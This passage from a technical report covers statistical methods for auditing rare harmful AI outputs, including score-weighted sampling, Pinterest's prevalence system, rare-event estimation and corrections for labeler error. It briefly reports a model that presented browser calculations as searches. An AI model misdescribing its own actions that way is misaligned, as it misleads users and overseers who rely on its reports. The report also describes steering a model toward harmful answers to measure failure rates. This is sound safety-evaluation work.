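Setting a minimum draw probability limits W. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) uses such a minimum to get valid intervals under any audit policy that meets it. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) first audits items at a constant rate, then sets each item's rate using models fitted to the labels.

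### Using a proxy of unknown quality

Shekhar and colleagues allow sampling in proportion to reported value times predicted error only if the predictions are known to be accurate for every transaction, for example always within 10% of the true error. Without that guarantee, the stakes must be set for the worst case, and the intervals become very wide. A harm score would have to be almost perfect to provide this guarantee. Harmless outputs have a label of 0, so each would need a score of exactly 0, and every harmful output would need a score close to 1.

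When the quality of the predictions is unknown, they use the scores to reduce noise without changing how items are sampled. After each draw, they take the difference between the drawn item's score and the average score they expected to draw, multiply it by a factor β and add the result to Z. The difference is zero on average, so the interval is valid whatever the score. They learn β from earlier draws. If the scores track the true errors, this correction cancels some of the sampling noise, and if they don't, β stays near zero.

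The savings grew with the correlation between scores and true errors. In one test, which used real house prices as the reported values and invented errors, a predictor with a correlation of 0.82 saved more than one with a correlation of 0.71. But one model generated the errors from the houses' features, and another learned to predict them from the same features, so there was no reason to expect a blind spot. The benefit would also be small for rare harm, since the flag in the original example pool explains only about 9% of the variation in the labels.

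Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, tested these methods on real labeling errors in three datasets: 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, 50,000 images from CIFAR-10N and 301,353 words of news text from CleanCoNLL. The table gives the median number of expert checks needed to estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points, at 95.5% confidence.

| Method | Wildlife | Images | News text |
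| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lin and colleagues, sampling by predicted uncertainty | 603 | 790 | 281 |
| Lin and colleagues, uniform sampling | 814 | 980 | 293 |
| Shekhar and colleagues, uniform sampling with β | 2,016 | 2,404 | 233 |
| Shekhar and colleagues, proportional to predicted error | over 5,000 | over 5,000 | 1,575 |

Sampling in proportion to predicted error was by far the worst method in every column. The best method for wildlife and images used approximate Neyman allocation, with a 30% uniform share in the wildlife test. Lin and colleagues' uniform sampling also did well, so most of the improvement over the older methods came from better intervals. A quarter of the audits behind the 233 for news text did not reach the target within 5,000 checks, so that result is weaker than it looks.

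The news text, with errors in 1.2% of words, is the closest of the three to rare harm, and the better sampling saved only 4% there. The margin of 2 percentage points is also larger than that error rate, so the test is little help in estimating how many labels an auditor would need to measure a prevalence of 0.1%.

Lin and colleagues also tried a Bayesian model, which needed only 250 checks to estimate a measure of wildlife diversity. Its intervals contained the true value at the moment of stopping in 96 of 100 audits. They contained it at every check up to that point in only 71 audits (53 with uniform sampling), so an auditor who stopped early for some other reason would have had less protection.

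### Sampling by a known bound on the error

Financial auditors have long sampled in proportion to size with good results, for a reason that does not carry over to harm scores. A sale recorded at $10 can be overstated by at most $10. If the auditor draws each item with probability proportional to this limit, then the item's weighted error (its error divided by its draw probability) is at most the total of all the limits. The auditor knows this bound before checking any transactions.

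Election auditors use the same idea. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (Hall, Miratrix and colleagues, 2009) reports the first four *risk-limiting* audits, all in 2008. To limit the risk of certifying a wrong result, such an audit has a high, predetermined chance of leading to a full hand count whenever the reported outcome is wrong. Officials counted random batches of ballots by hand and compared them with the machine totals. One available method draws each batch with probability proportional to the largest error it could contain.

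Earlier election auditors checked whether the sample was large enough to find at least one error if the outcome was wrong. Hall and colleagues instead check whether a wrong outcome would probably have produced more errors than the audit found. An exact binomial limit is based on the same reasoning. Election officials with weak evidence can count every ballot, but an auditor with 5,000 labels for a million outputs can only report a wide interval.

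The method works only if the bounds are true. A New Jersey law allowed auditors to assume that machines had miscounted no more than 20% of the votes in any district. Under that assumption, an error large enough to change the outcome must be spread over many districts, so a sample is likely to find some of it. If the assumption is wrong, the error could be in a few districts that the sample misses.

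A harm score of one in a million is a prediction, so the output can still be harmful and have a label of 1. The only upper bound that holds for every output's label is 1, and sampling in proportion to that bound gives a uniform audit. If the auditor instead wanted to count how many times users saw harmful outputs, the number of views would be a useful bound. An output viewed ten times can add at most ten to that count, so the auditor could safely sample in proportion to views.

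## How has score-weighted sampling worked in practice?

Pinterest has used score-weighted sampling every day for over a year, and its samples contain 6 to 11 times as many violations as they would without the score. It is less clear how much precision this adds, and the company's published tests don't cover a score that misses a whole kind of harm. AI developers have published rates for rare harms in real traffic, but they used uniform samples or did not disclose how they sampled.

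### Pinterest's daily sample

The fullest public account of such a system comes from Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They estimate the share of a day's views that went to content violating a given policy. The system sets each item's chance of selection from its views, which are a safe basis for this measure, and a risk score from Pinterest's safety models:

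draw weight = views × (score^g + floor)

The power g controls how strongly the score affects an item's chance of being sampled, and Pinterest uses g = 1 in production. The floor is a small constant that keeps every weight above zero. Items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median, so new content still has a normal chance of entering the sample.

Pinterest has billions of views a day, spread over tens of millions of items, so the system selects the sample in a single pass. For each item, it draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and computes −ln(U)/weight, then keeps the n items with the smallest results. An item with ten times the weight gets a result one tenth as large on average, and the chance that a given item has the smallest result is exactly its share of the total weight. The method never selects the same item twice and only needs to store the n items with the smallest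 results so far.

A large language model labels the sampled items, and people check a random subset. The estimate is then

estimated prevalence = Σ (views × y/q) ÷ Σ (views/q), with both sums over the draws

The system also stores each sampled item's views by country, part of the site and age of the content, so analysts can estimate prevalence for any of these segments from the same sample.

| Policy area | Labels per day | Violations in the sample, compared with sampling by views alone | Smallest weekly change it can usually detect |
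| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50,000 | 6.0 times as many | 6.0% |
| B | 100,000 | 11.4 times as many | 6.5% |
| C | 10,000 | 10.8 times as many | 5.0% |

(The changes in the last column are relative to the area's usual prevalence, and the system would detect a change of that size 80% of the time.)

The third column gives a rough ceiling on how many labels the score saves. The variance depends on the sum of 1/q over the violating views. For a given share of violations in the sample, this sum is lowest when every violating view has the same chance of selection. Finding 11 times as many violations cuts the required labels 11-fold only in that case. The actual saving could be much smaller, and proportional sampling in the example pool saved nothing. Dobi and colleagues don't report how much the score narrowed the intervals in production.

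Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, but the table implies rough lower limits. Detecting a 5% weekly change in area C requires a daily standard error of about 3.4% of the prevalence. The relative error can't be much below one over the square root of the number of violations found, so the sample of 10,000 must contain at least about 890 violations. Dividing that share (8.9%) by 10.8 gives a prevalence of at least about 0.8% of views. The same calculation gives lower limits of about 0.2% for area A and 0.05% for area B. Violations in areas A and C are therefore probably more common than harm in the example pool (0.11%).

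### How strongly should the score tilt the sample?

Dobi and colleagues tested different values of g on a simulated population of 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violating. Scores averaged 0.8 for violating items and 0.2 for the rest. For each value of g, they drew 500 samples of 10,000 items. The table gives interval widths relative to the width at g = 1. The last column is calculated from the same score distributions, for an estimate that divides by the known total of views rather than a total estimated from the sample.

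| Power g | Violating share of the sample | Effective sample size ÷ draws | Width in the simulation | Calculated width, total views known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (views only) | 0.5% | 1 | 1.85 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.43 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | about 5% | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.01 | 2.9 | 0.44 |

Raising g from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, and raising g to 2 narrowed it by a further 15%. At g = 4, the sample contained far more violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at g = 1.

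If the score were a calibrated chance of violation, g = 1 would be proportional sampling and would not narrow the interval at all. It helps here because the simulated score changes much more slowly than the true chance. From the two score distributions, the odds that an item with score s is violating are

odds = (1/199) × (s/(1 − s))^4.5

The chance of violation is about 1 in 100,000 at a score of 0.2, 1 in 200 at 0.5 and 72% at 0.8. At low scores it grows roughly as s^4.5, so its square root grows roughly as s^2.25. For low-scoring items, weighting by the score raised to a power near 2 is therefore close to the square-root rule, while a power of 4 is nearly the same as sampling in proportion to the chance of violation.

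But the square-root rule does not explain why g = 4 did so badly. At higher scores, where most violating items are, the chance that an item violates rises faster than s^4.5 before leveling off near 1. A steeper power fits that range better, and if the total number of views were known, g = 4 would give the narrowest interval of the four.

The problem comes from estimating the total number of views. With g = 4, an item scored 0.05 is 10,000 times less likely per view to enter the sample than one scored 0.5. If no such item enters, the estimated total is too low and the estimated prevalence too high, but if one does, its large weight inflates the total and lowers the prevalence. At g = 4 the estimates averaged 7.5% above the true value, and Dobi and colleagues also attribute this to the instability of this kind of ratio.

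An auditor of model outputs knows the pool size, N, and can avoid the problem by dividing by it. But the last column makes steep powers look too good. Only about one in 6,000 violating items in this simulation scores below 0.2, so the population's 1,500 violating items probably include none that the score badly misses.

For a new policy, Dobi and colleagues recommend testing g = 0 and g = 1 for a few days. The team then raises g to find more violations, as long as the effective sample size stays above a target, and stops at the smallest g that finds enough. Because finding more violations is a goal of search rather than estimation, the minimum effective sample size is needed to protect the estimate.

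### Does drift only widen the intervals?

Dobi and colleagues say that less accurate scores can widen the intervals instead of biasing the estimates, because reweighting corrects for the sampling. They tested this by redrawing the scores so that violating and harmless items had more similar scores.

| Drift | Average score, violating | Average score, harmless | Bias | Interval width | Violating share of the sample | Effective sample size ÷ draws |
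| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.2% | 1 | 1.9% | 0.43 |
| Moderate | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.0% | 1.27 | 1.2% | 0.43 |
| Severe | 0.50 | 0.29 | +0.2% | 1.63 | 0.8% | 0.49 |

The estimates stayed correct on average, but the intervals widened by 27% and 63%. The effective sample size barely changed because it does not depend on the labels. Pinterest therefore also tracks the number of violations found, but that number is ambiguous because it also falls when the platform becomes safer.

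This test blurred the scores but did not create a blind spot. Even under severe drift, only about 1.5% of violating items score below 0.1, and an item scored 0.1 is still sampled about a third as often as it would be if sampling ignored the score.

Suppose instead that 500 of the 1,500 violating items had a score of 0.001. With 10,000 draws and g = 1, the sample would contain 0.08 of these items on average. On 92% of days it would contain none, so the estimate would be about a third too low, and the reported interval would not widen. On most of the remaining days it would contain exactly one, which would add about 2 percentage points to an estimate that should be 0.5%. As in the blind-spot pool, these rare jumps would keep the average estimate across days almost right.

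The floor in the simulation is too low to help. Adding a floor to every score is equivalent to drawing part of the sample by views alone. That part is floor/(average score + floor) of the sample, or one draw in 200,000 at the simulation's floor of one in a million. A floor of 0.05 would raise it to 20%, and the sample would contain about 3.4 of the hidden items a day. This would widen the interval by only about 8% when the scores are good and the total number of views is known. Dobi and colleagues advise setting the floor below the lowest observed score, but at g = 1 a floor that low can at most double an item's weight.

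Running the audit every day helps because the team can average the results, which it can't do with a single audit. Over a year, the sample would include about 30 of the hidden items, so the yearly average would be roughly right as long as nobody discarded the days with sudden jumps. Pinterest's system flags days when a few heavily weighted items dominate the estimate, and experts review those items before the team accepts the change as real.

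Whenever Pinterest updates the score model, it also compares estimates based on the old and new scores. So far the differences have mostly been modest changes in interval width. But two versions of a model may well miss the same content, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate. Comparing with a sample drawn by views alone would be a better test, but Pinterest treats that as optional.

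### Reusing one calibration across experiments

Pinterest runs hundreds of experiments at once, each comparing two or more versions of the site, called arms. Labeling about 60,000 items per arm per day would take on the order of a billion labels a year for each content category. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest avoids this by reusing the labels from its daily sample.

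They divide the scores into buckets, often ten of equal width, and estimate the share of views in each bucket that belongs to the category. For any arm, the estimate is then

estimated prevalence = Σ (arm's share of views in the bucket) × (bucket's rate), summed over buckets

The shares come from logs, so a new experiment needs no new labels. The system covers about 250 arms a day in six content categories.

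The method assumes that each bucket has the same rate in every arm. In the example pool, an experiment that halved the flagged group's share from 1% to 0.5% would lower the estimate from 0.11% to 0.06%. But if the experiment doubled the harm among unflagged outputs without changing the scores, the estimate would stay the same. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail. For instance, among items with the same score, AI-generated images may be more common in art than in home decor.

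One of their experiments shows a possible failure. The researchers filtered out items with high scores in one of two categories and measured the effect both ways.

| Category | Reduction in prevalence, direct labels | Reduction in prevalence, reused calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.70 percentage points | 1.03 percentage points |
| 2 | 0.31 percentage points | 0.49 percentage points |

The reused calibration gave an effect about 50% larger in both categories. Sampling error could explain some of this. Another plausible cause is that the site fills the gaps with similar items that score just below the cutoff, which raises the rates in the lower buckets, and the old calibration misses that rise. The same could happen whenever a team uses a score to remove harmful outputs and then reuses it to estimate how many are left.

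In about 300 checks, the method's 95% interval contained the estimate from direct labels 92% of the time, and the two methods' intervals overlapped 96% of the time. The overlap rate, which Xu and colleagues consider easier to interpret, suggests some real disagreement, because two independent 95% intervals of similar width should overlap about 99% of the time if both methods are right.

The method is better at detecting small changes. In another experiment, direct labeling put prevalence at 3.83% in one arm and 3.67% in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. The reused calibration gave the same average difference of 0.16 points, with the second arm consistently lower from day to day. This consistency shows that the mix of scores changed. But every day's estimate uses the same bucket rates, so whether prevalence changed by as much still depends on those rates being right.

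### Estimating rare outputs by generating them

Researchers can also use importance weights to estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a particular prompt. Here there is no fixed pool, and the researcher can generate as many answers as the computing budget allows. Angell and colleagues do this with an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often:

1. Find a direction in the model's internal activations that separates harmful from harmless answers.
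2. Add a multiple of it while the model writes, and generate answers from this altered model.
3. Weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, and average over all the answers.

The altered model serves as the proxy. Both models assign an exact probability to any text, so the weights are exact, as they are when an auditor sets the draw probabilities for a pool.

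In tests on small open models, score-weighted sampling matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison on harmful requests left out any request for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it doesn't show how well the method works for the rarest failures. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and another model judges which answers are harmful.

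Angell and colleagues use a defensive mixture, but they blend the two models' probabilities for each token (word fragment) instead of for whole answers. If the original model has a share α at every step, the weight after t steps can be as high as (1/α)^t. With α = 0.5 and t = 20, the limit is about a million, whereas mixing whole answers would limit the weight to 2. They also keep t small by letting the altered model write only the first part of the answer.

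An estimate for one prompt is weak evidence about real traffic. When another model reworded the requests without trying to defeat the safeguards, the estimated chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* instead generates answers only from the original model. The algorithm pauses at intervals, sorts the unfinished answers into groups, copies those in sparse groups, and drops some from crowded ones. Each group keeps its total weight, so the estimate is unbiased under any grouping, and better groupings make it more precise.

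The paper compared the methods on toxic stories from a small model, for a prompt where about 1 story in 80,000 is toxic. Each method generated 14,336 stories per run.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sampling (calculated) | 1.24 in 100,000 | 2.9 in 100,000 |
| Altered model | 1.67 in 100,000 | 3.7 in 100,000 |
| Weighted ensemble, one of the better versions | 1.25 in 100,000 | 2.1 in 100,000 |

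For this prompt, the altered model did worse than ordinary sampling, while the weighted ensemble did about as well as ordinary sampling with twice as many samples. The results still varied between runs by more than the quantity being estimated. The reference value of 1.24 is based on only about 13 toxic stories in a million, so small differences between the averages mean little. The savings that Angell and colleagues found evidently depend on the prompts and on how well the altered model suits them.

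The researchers also widened the definition of "toxic" after generating the stories, using a different prompt. The altered model had estimated the original rate to within about 3%, but its estimate for the widest definition was 58% too low. A weighted ensemble's estimate was off by about 1%. The altered model had been tuned to one kind of story and rarely wrote the kinds that the wider definition added. An auditor who reuses a score-weighted sample under a broader harm policy could underestimate harm for the same reason.

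*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied even rarer events, where very small models produce a particular token with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs that trigger the token often found none and estimated the probability as zero. An older method based on the models' internal activations avoided estimates of zero but tended to overestimate.

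The best method therefore depends on how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. One common penalty for an estimate p̂ of a true probability p is p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1. This penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu propose a version that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how unequal the penalties are. Their estimator, which reaches the rare event through a series of less rare ones, often did best when the penalties were roughly equal. The older method could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily.

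*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* shows that the overall failure rate can reveal little about which prompts fail. When Qwen 2.5 7B was tested on 5,694 prompts, 7.50% of its answers were unsafe with five answers per prompt and 7.54% with 150. But the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. Among prompts with no failures in the first five answers, the top tenth of a learned ranking contained 25% of those that later failed.

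### What AI developers have published

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often ChatGPT conversations show signs of serious distress.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
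| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

(For suicide, the figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs.)

OpenAI says these estimates are initial and may change materially. It gives no sample size, sampling method or error bars, so outsiders can't tell whether it used a score to choose which conversations to examine. Estimating a rate of 0.01% with a relative standard error of 20% would take a uniform sample of about 250,000 messages. The figures also describe the conversations rather than how often ChatGPT responded badly. For bad responses, OpenAI reports only relative changes, such as a 65% reduction in responses that fell short of its standards in mental health conversations.

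OpenAI also publishes scores on deliberately difficult conversations. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that these error rates do not represent average traffic. Reweighting could correct for the difficulty only if each conversation had entered the test set with a known probability.

The company disclosed much more about its sampling in June 2026, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, replaced the last answer with one from a new model, and had another model check it for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After release, they ran the same checks on real traffic to test the predictions. They chose the user messages uniformly at random and analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases. The sample excluded business accounts, programming tools, temporary chats, conversations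 with attached files and users who had not allowed such use of their data, so the rates apply only to the remaining traffic.

The predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The worst error for GPT-5.4 involved the model using its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which better sampling would not fix.

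Uniform sampling limits how rare a behavior an audit can measure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. The four releases averaged about 325,000 conversations each, so a behavior at that rate would appear 1.6 times per release on average, and about 20% of the time it would not appear at all.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used a random sample of about 100,000 public conversations. They note that, by the rule of three, a behavior needs a rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing in the sample. The production rates they used for comparison are also very uncertain for the rarest behaviors, since a behavior with a rate of 0.001% would appear only about twice in 200,000 conversations.

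Samples this large are practical for OpenAI because a model does the checking, but not for an auditor with 5,000 human labels. OpenAI does use a cheap signal to decide where to look for problems. It has had models search past conversations for users who became more upset as the conversation went on, then assess whether ChatGPT had contributed. This can uncover unexpected problems but can't show how common they are.

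To measure rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample conversations where misbehavior is more likely and then correct for the bias. The proxy would have to score each conversation before the new model answers, much as Uesato and colleagues predicted failures from an agent's starting conditions.

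## What do mistakes by the auditor do to the estimate?

When harm is rare, a labeler who mistakes one in a thousand harmless outputs for harmful ones can double the estimate. Reweighting doesn't help, because it corrects for how the outputs were sampled, not for wrong labels.

The labeler may be a person or a language model. *Sensitivity*, S, is the share of harmful outputs that the labeler calls harmful, also known as recall. The *false positive rate*, F, is the share of harmless outputs that the labeler calls harmful. (Some papers use *specificity*, which is 1 − F.) If both rates are the same throughout the pool, the audit's estimate averages

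measured prevalence = S × p + F × (1 − p)

A labeler who misses 10% of harms lowers the estimate by at most 10%. False positives can raise it by much more, because nearly the whole pool is harmless. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all recorded harms false. Dobi and colleagues calculate that with a sensitivity of 90%, the estimate would then be 90% too high. With those error rates, the estimate is too high whenever the true prevalence is below about 1%.

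In the example pool, a perfectly sensitive labeler with a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce these labels if it read everything:

| Group | Harmful outputs | Harmless outputs labeled harmful | Share of "harmful" labels that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| Unflagged | 99 | 990 | 91% |
| Whole pool | 1,099 | 999 | 48% |

### False finds with large weights

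Almost all the false harms are in the unflagged group, where score-based sampling gives each harm found a large importance weight. The table shows the results for that group in an audit with 5,000 draws.

| Sampling | Weight of each unflagged find | Real finds per audit | False finds per audit | Chance of at least one false find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 200 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 99% |
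| Square-root rule | 261 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 98% |
| Proportional, 20% uniform | 733 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 74% |
| Proportional | 2,198 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 36% |

The auditor's mistakes add an average of 990 false harms to the estimate under every sampling design, because reweighting is unbiased for the total number of outputs the auditor would label harmful, whether or not those labels are correct. Under proportional sampling, most audits avoid this error because they include few unflagged outputs, but a single mistake on one of those outputs triples the estimate. Under the square-root rule, the estimate averages about 2,098, and its standard error rises from 184 to about 540. More labels would narrow the interval but would not remove the bias.

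The draws that protect against a blind spot are therefore the most vulnerable to labeling errors. In the blind-spot pool, the unflagged group has 500 harmful outputs, and the auditor would wrongly label about 990 harmless ones as harmful, so about two thirds of the harmful labels in that group would be mistakes. The auditor will overstate the blind spot by accepting all of these labels, but will miss it by discarding the surprising ones.

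If the auditor only wants an upper limit on prevalence, false positives are the safer mistake because they make the limit too high, whereas missed harms can make it too low. If 994 unflagged draws produce no "harmful" labels, the exact limit of 2,980 applies to outputs that the labeler would call harmful. If the labeler recognizes only half of all harmful outputs, the limit on real harms doubles to 5,960.

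### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the auditor knows S and F, solving the formula above for p removes the bias:

p = (measured prevalence − F) / (S − F)

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator for medical screening tests in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as judges. In the example pool, the measured prevalence is 0.21%, and subtracting a false positive rate of 0.1% recovers the true total of 1,099. But the estimate depends heavily on F. An auditor who believed F was 0.05% would estimate 1,599 harmful outputs, and one who believed it was 0.2% would estimate 98.

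The auditor has to estimate both rates by comparing some of the labels with a more reliable judgment, such as an expert's. Dobi and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate, assuming that the three estimates are independent:

Var(p̂) ≈ [Var(measured prevalence) + p² × Var(Ŝ) + (1 − p)² × Var(F̂)] / (S − F)²

When p is small, multiplying by p² makes the uncertainty about sensitivity negligible, but the uncertainty about F still affects the estimate almost in full. If F is 0.1%, the auditor needs about 20,700 checked negatives (outputs that an expert has confirmed are harmless) to keep the error from uncertainty about F to 20% of the example pool's prevalence, which is four times the whole audit budget. With 1,000 checked negatives and no false positives among them, the rule of three still gives an upper bound on F of 0.3%, almost three times the prevalence.

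*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when S − F is small. For rare harms it can be unstable even when S − F is close to 1, because the numerator is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged whether pairs of review comments were similar and got 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%) wrong. The researchers set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the measured share fell below 3.2%. That may be fine for common outcomes, but if an auditor used such a labeler to measure a harm with a true rate of 0.1%, roughly half of the corrected estimates would be zero.

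Other recent studies had similar problems. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on one dataset from only three labels, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction shrank a difference between two test conditions from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. Corrections cannot recover those defects because they only rescale what the judge reports.

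Rechecking only the outputs that the labeler called harmful takes much less work. In an audit of the example pool under the square-root rule, the labeler would call about 126 outputs harmful, five of them wrongly. An expert who reviewed all 126 without making mistakes would remove the false positives, leaving only the missed harms. But a second opinion helps only if it is more accurate than the first, or at least wrong about different outputs. That is hard to arrange for borderline cases, and Dobi and colleagues report that most of their labeler's false positives are borderline.

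### Pinterest's comparison of labelers

Dobi and colleagues compared language models with human reviewers on items that policy experts had already judged. The table gives differences, in percentage points, relative to a single review by a trained professional who was not a policy expert.

| Labeler | Sensitivity, area A | False positive rate, area A | Sensitivity, area B | False positive rate, area B |
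| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority of three human reviews | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning) | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three model labels | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

Sensitivity differed between these models by 18 points in area A and about 16 in area B, so switching models could look like a change in harm. Pinterest therefore retests the labeler against expert judgments whenever the model changes. A majority vote of three models was less erratic than the individual models. In area B it came within a point of the single human reviewer on both measures, and in area A it made fewer false positives but missed more violations.

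If three labelers each had a false positive rate of 0.1% and made mistakes independently, a majority vote would cut the rate to about three in a million. Pinterest's results suggest that real mistakes overlap. A rate can't be negative, so a single human reviewer in area A must have had a false positive rate of at least 2.7%. If reviewers' mistakes were independent, a majority vote among three should have lowered that rate by about 2.5 points or more, but the rate fell by only 1.9 points.

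These rates can't be applied directly to a pool, because the experts' test set presumably has far more hard cases than ordinary traffic does. A false positive rate of 2.7% would produce about 26,700 false harms among the unflagged outputs of the example pool, 24 times the real total. Pinterest's rule is to estimate S and F on a random part of the same weighted sample it uses for prevalence, with the same importance weights. The error rates then reflect the content that users actually saw, even if the labeler does worse on risky or popular items.

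This is the right target, but the validation sample has the same weakness as the audit. It includes few low-scoring items, and one mistake among them can dominate the estimate of F.

Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure. It applies the correction when the estimated F reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the difference between model and human labels approaches the smallest change the system is meant to detect. In the example pool, the first threshold is a false positive rate of about one in 8,000. Showing that the rate is lower would take about 25,000 uniformly drawn negatives with no false positives.

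### Reading the records that a screen rejected

*Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) estimates how many Texas police crash reports from 2017 to 2025 mention that someone involved was pregnant. A keyword screen flagged 6,840 of about 5 million narratives. A model called Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, read all of the flagged narratives and classified 5,333 as describing a pregnancy. It also read 499,306 narratives drawn at random from those the screen had rejected.

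The model flagged 45 apparent pregnancies in that second group. Human readers checked 42 of them and confirmed only 14. The model's false positive rate in the group was only about 6 in 100,000, but two-thirds of the flags they checked were wrong because real cases were even rarer. Scaled up to the whole group, the flags would have implied about 450 missed cases without human checking, while the confirmed cases implied about 148. The most common source of confusion was the word "expecting", as in a driver expecting traffic to stop.

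Rafe and Das applied the Rogan–Gladen correction only within the flagged group, where about 78% of narratives described a pregnancy. They explain that applying it to the full set, where the rate is about one in a thousand, would be invalid because false cases would outnumber real ones unless specificity were nearly perfect. They estimated specificity at 100%, but from only 27 negatives, too few to rule out a false positive rate of 10%. This matters little in the flagged group, since only about 1,500 narratives there could be wrongly counted as pregnancies. Their final estimate, which allows for uncertainty in the specificity, was 5,467 crashes, with a 95% interval from 5,306 to 5,577.

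The researchers then looked for pregnancies that both the screen and the model had missed. Coders read 1,446 of the narratives that the model had rejected, including all 546 with scores of 0.10 or above, and found no pregnancies. The researchers also searched the 456,920 narratives with the lowest possible score for 27 additional terms. Two matched, and neither described a pregnancy. This is good evidence that the screen missed little, but it depended on a model that could process half a million records. An auditor with 5,000 labels for the rejected group would have expected to find about 0.14 real cases.

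Validation doesn't show whether the records are complete. The researchers estimate that police narratives mention only about 3% of the pregnant drivers who would be expected in crashes. An audit of model outputs would likewise miss harms that aren't visible in the text.

### Multicalibrated labelers

The Rogan–Gladen correction also assumes that S and F are the same for the validation outputs and the audited outputs. Suppose a labeler wrongly flags 1% of harmless fiction but only 0.05% of other harmless outputs. If fiction rises from 5% to 10% of the pool, the overall false positive rate rises from about 0.10% to 0.15%. An auditor who kept using the old rate would report about 475 extra harms per million outputs, a 43% increase in the example pool, even though the true harm rate had not changed.

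Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, propose a labeler whose probabilities are calibrated within many kinds of content as well as overall. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, give a definition that is sufficient for this purpose. Let r(x) be the predicted chance that an output with features x is harmful, and let c(x) be any weighting from a chosen collection, such as 1 for fiction and 0 for everything else. The predictions are *multicalibrated* to within α if, for every weighting in the collection,

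|average of c(x) × (y − r(x))| ≤ α

An algorithm can achieve this by repeatedly finding a weighting for which the predictions fail the test and adjusting them.

Let w(x) be the share of outputs with features x in the new pool divided by their share in the old pool. If the chance of harm given x has not changed, the new prevalence is the old pool's average of w(x) × y. If w is also in the collection, the old pool's average of w(x) × (y − r(x)) is close to zero, so the average prediction r(x) over the new pool is close to the new prevalence. Computing this average requires no new labels.

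In a simulation by Linder and colleagues, the bias of standard methods grew as the populations became more different, while the multicalibrated estimate stayed nearly unbiased. Multicalibration also substantially reduced bias in estimates of employment across US states and in the classification of political texts from four countries. Linder and colleagues caution that the calibration data should cover the main features that may differ between the populations.

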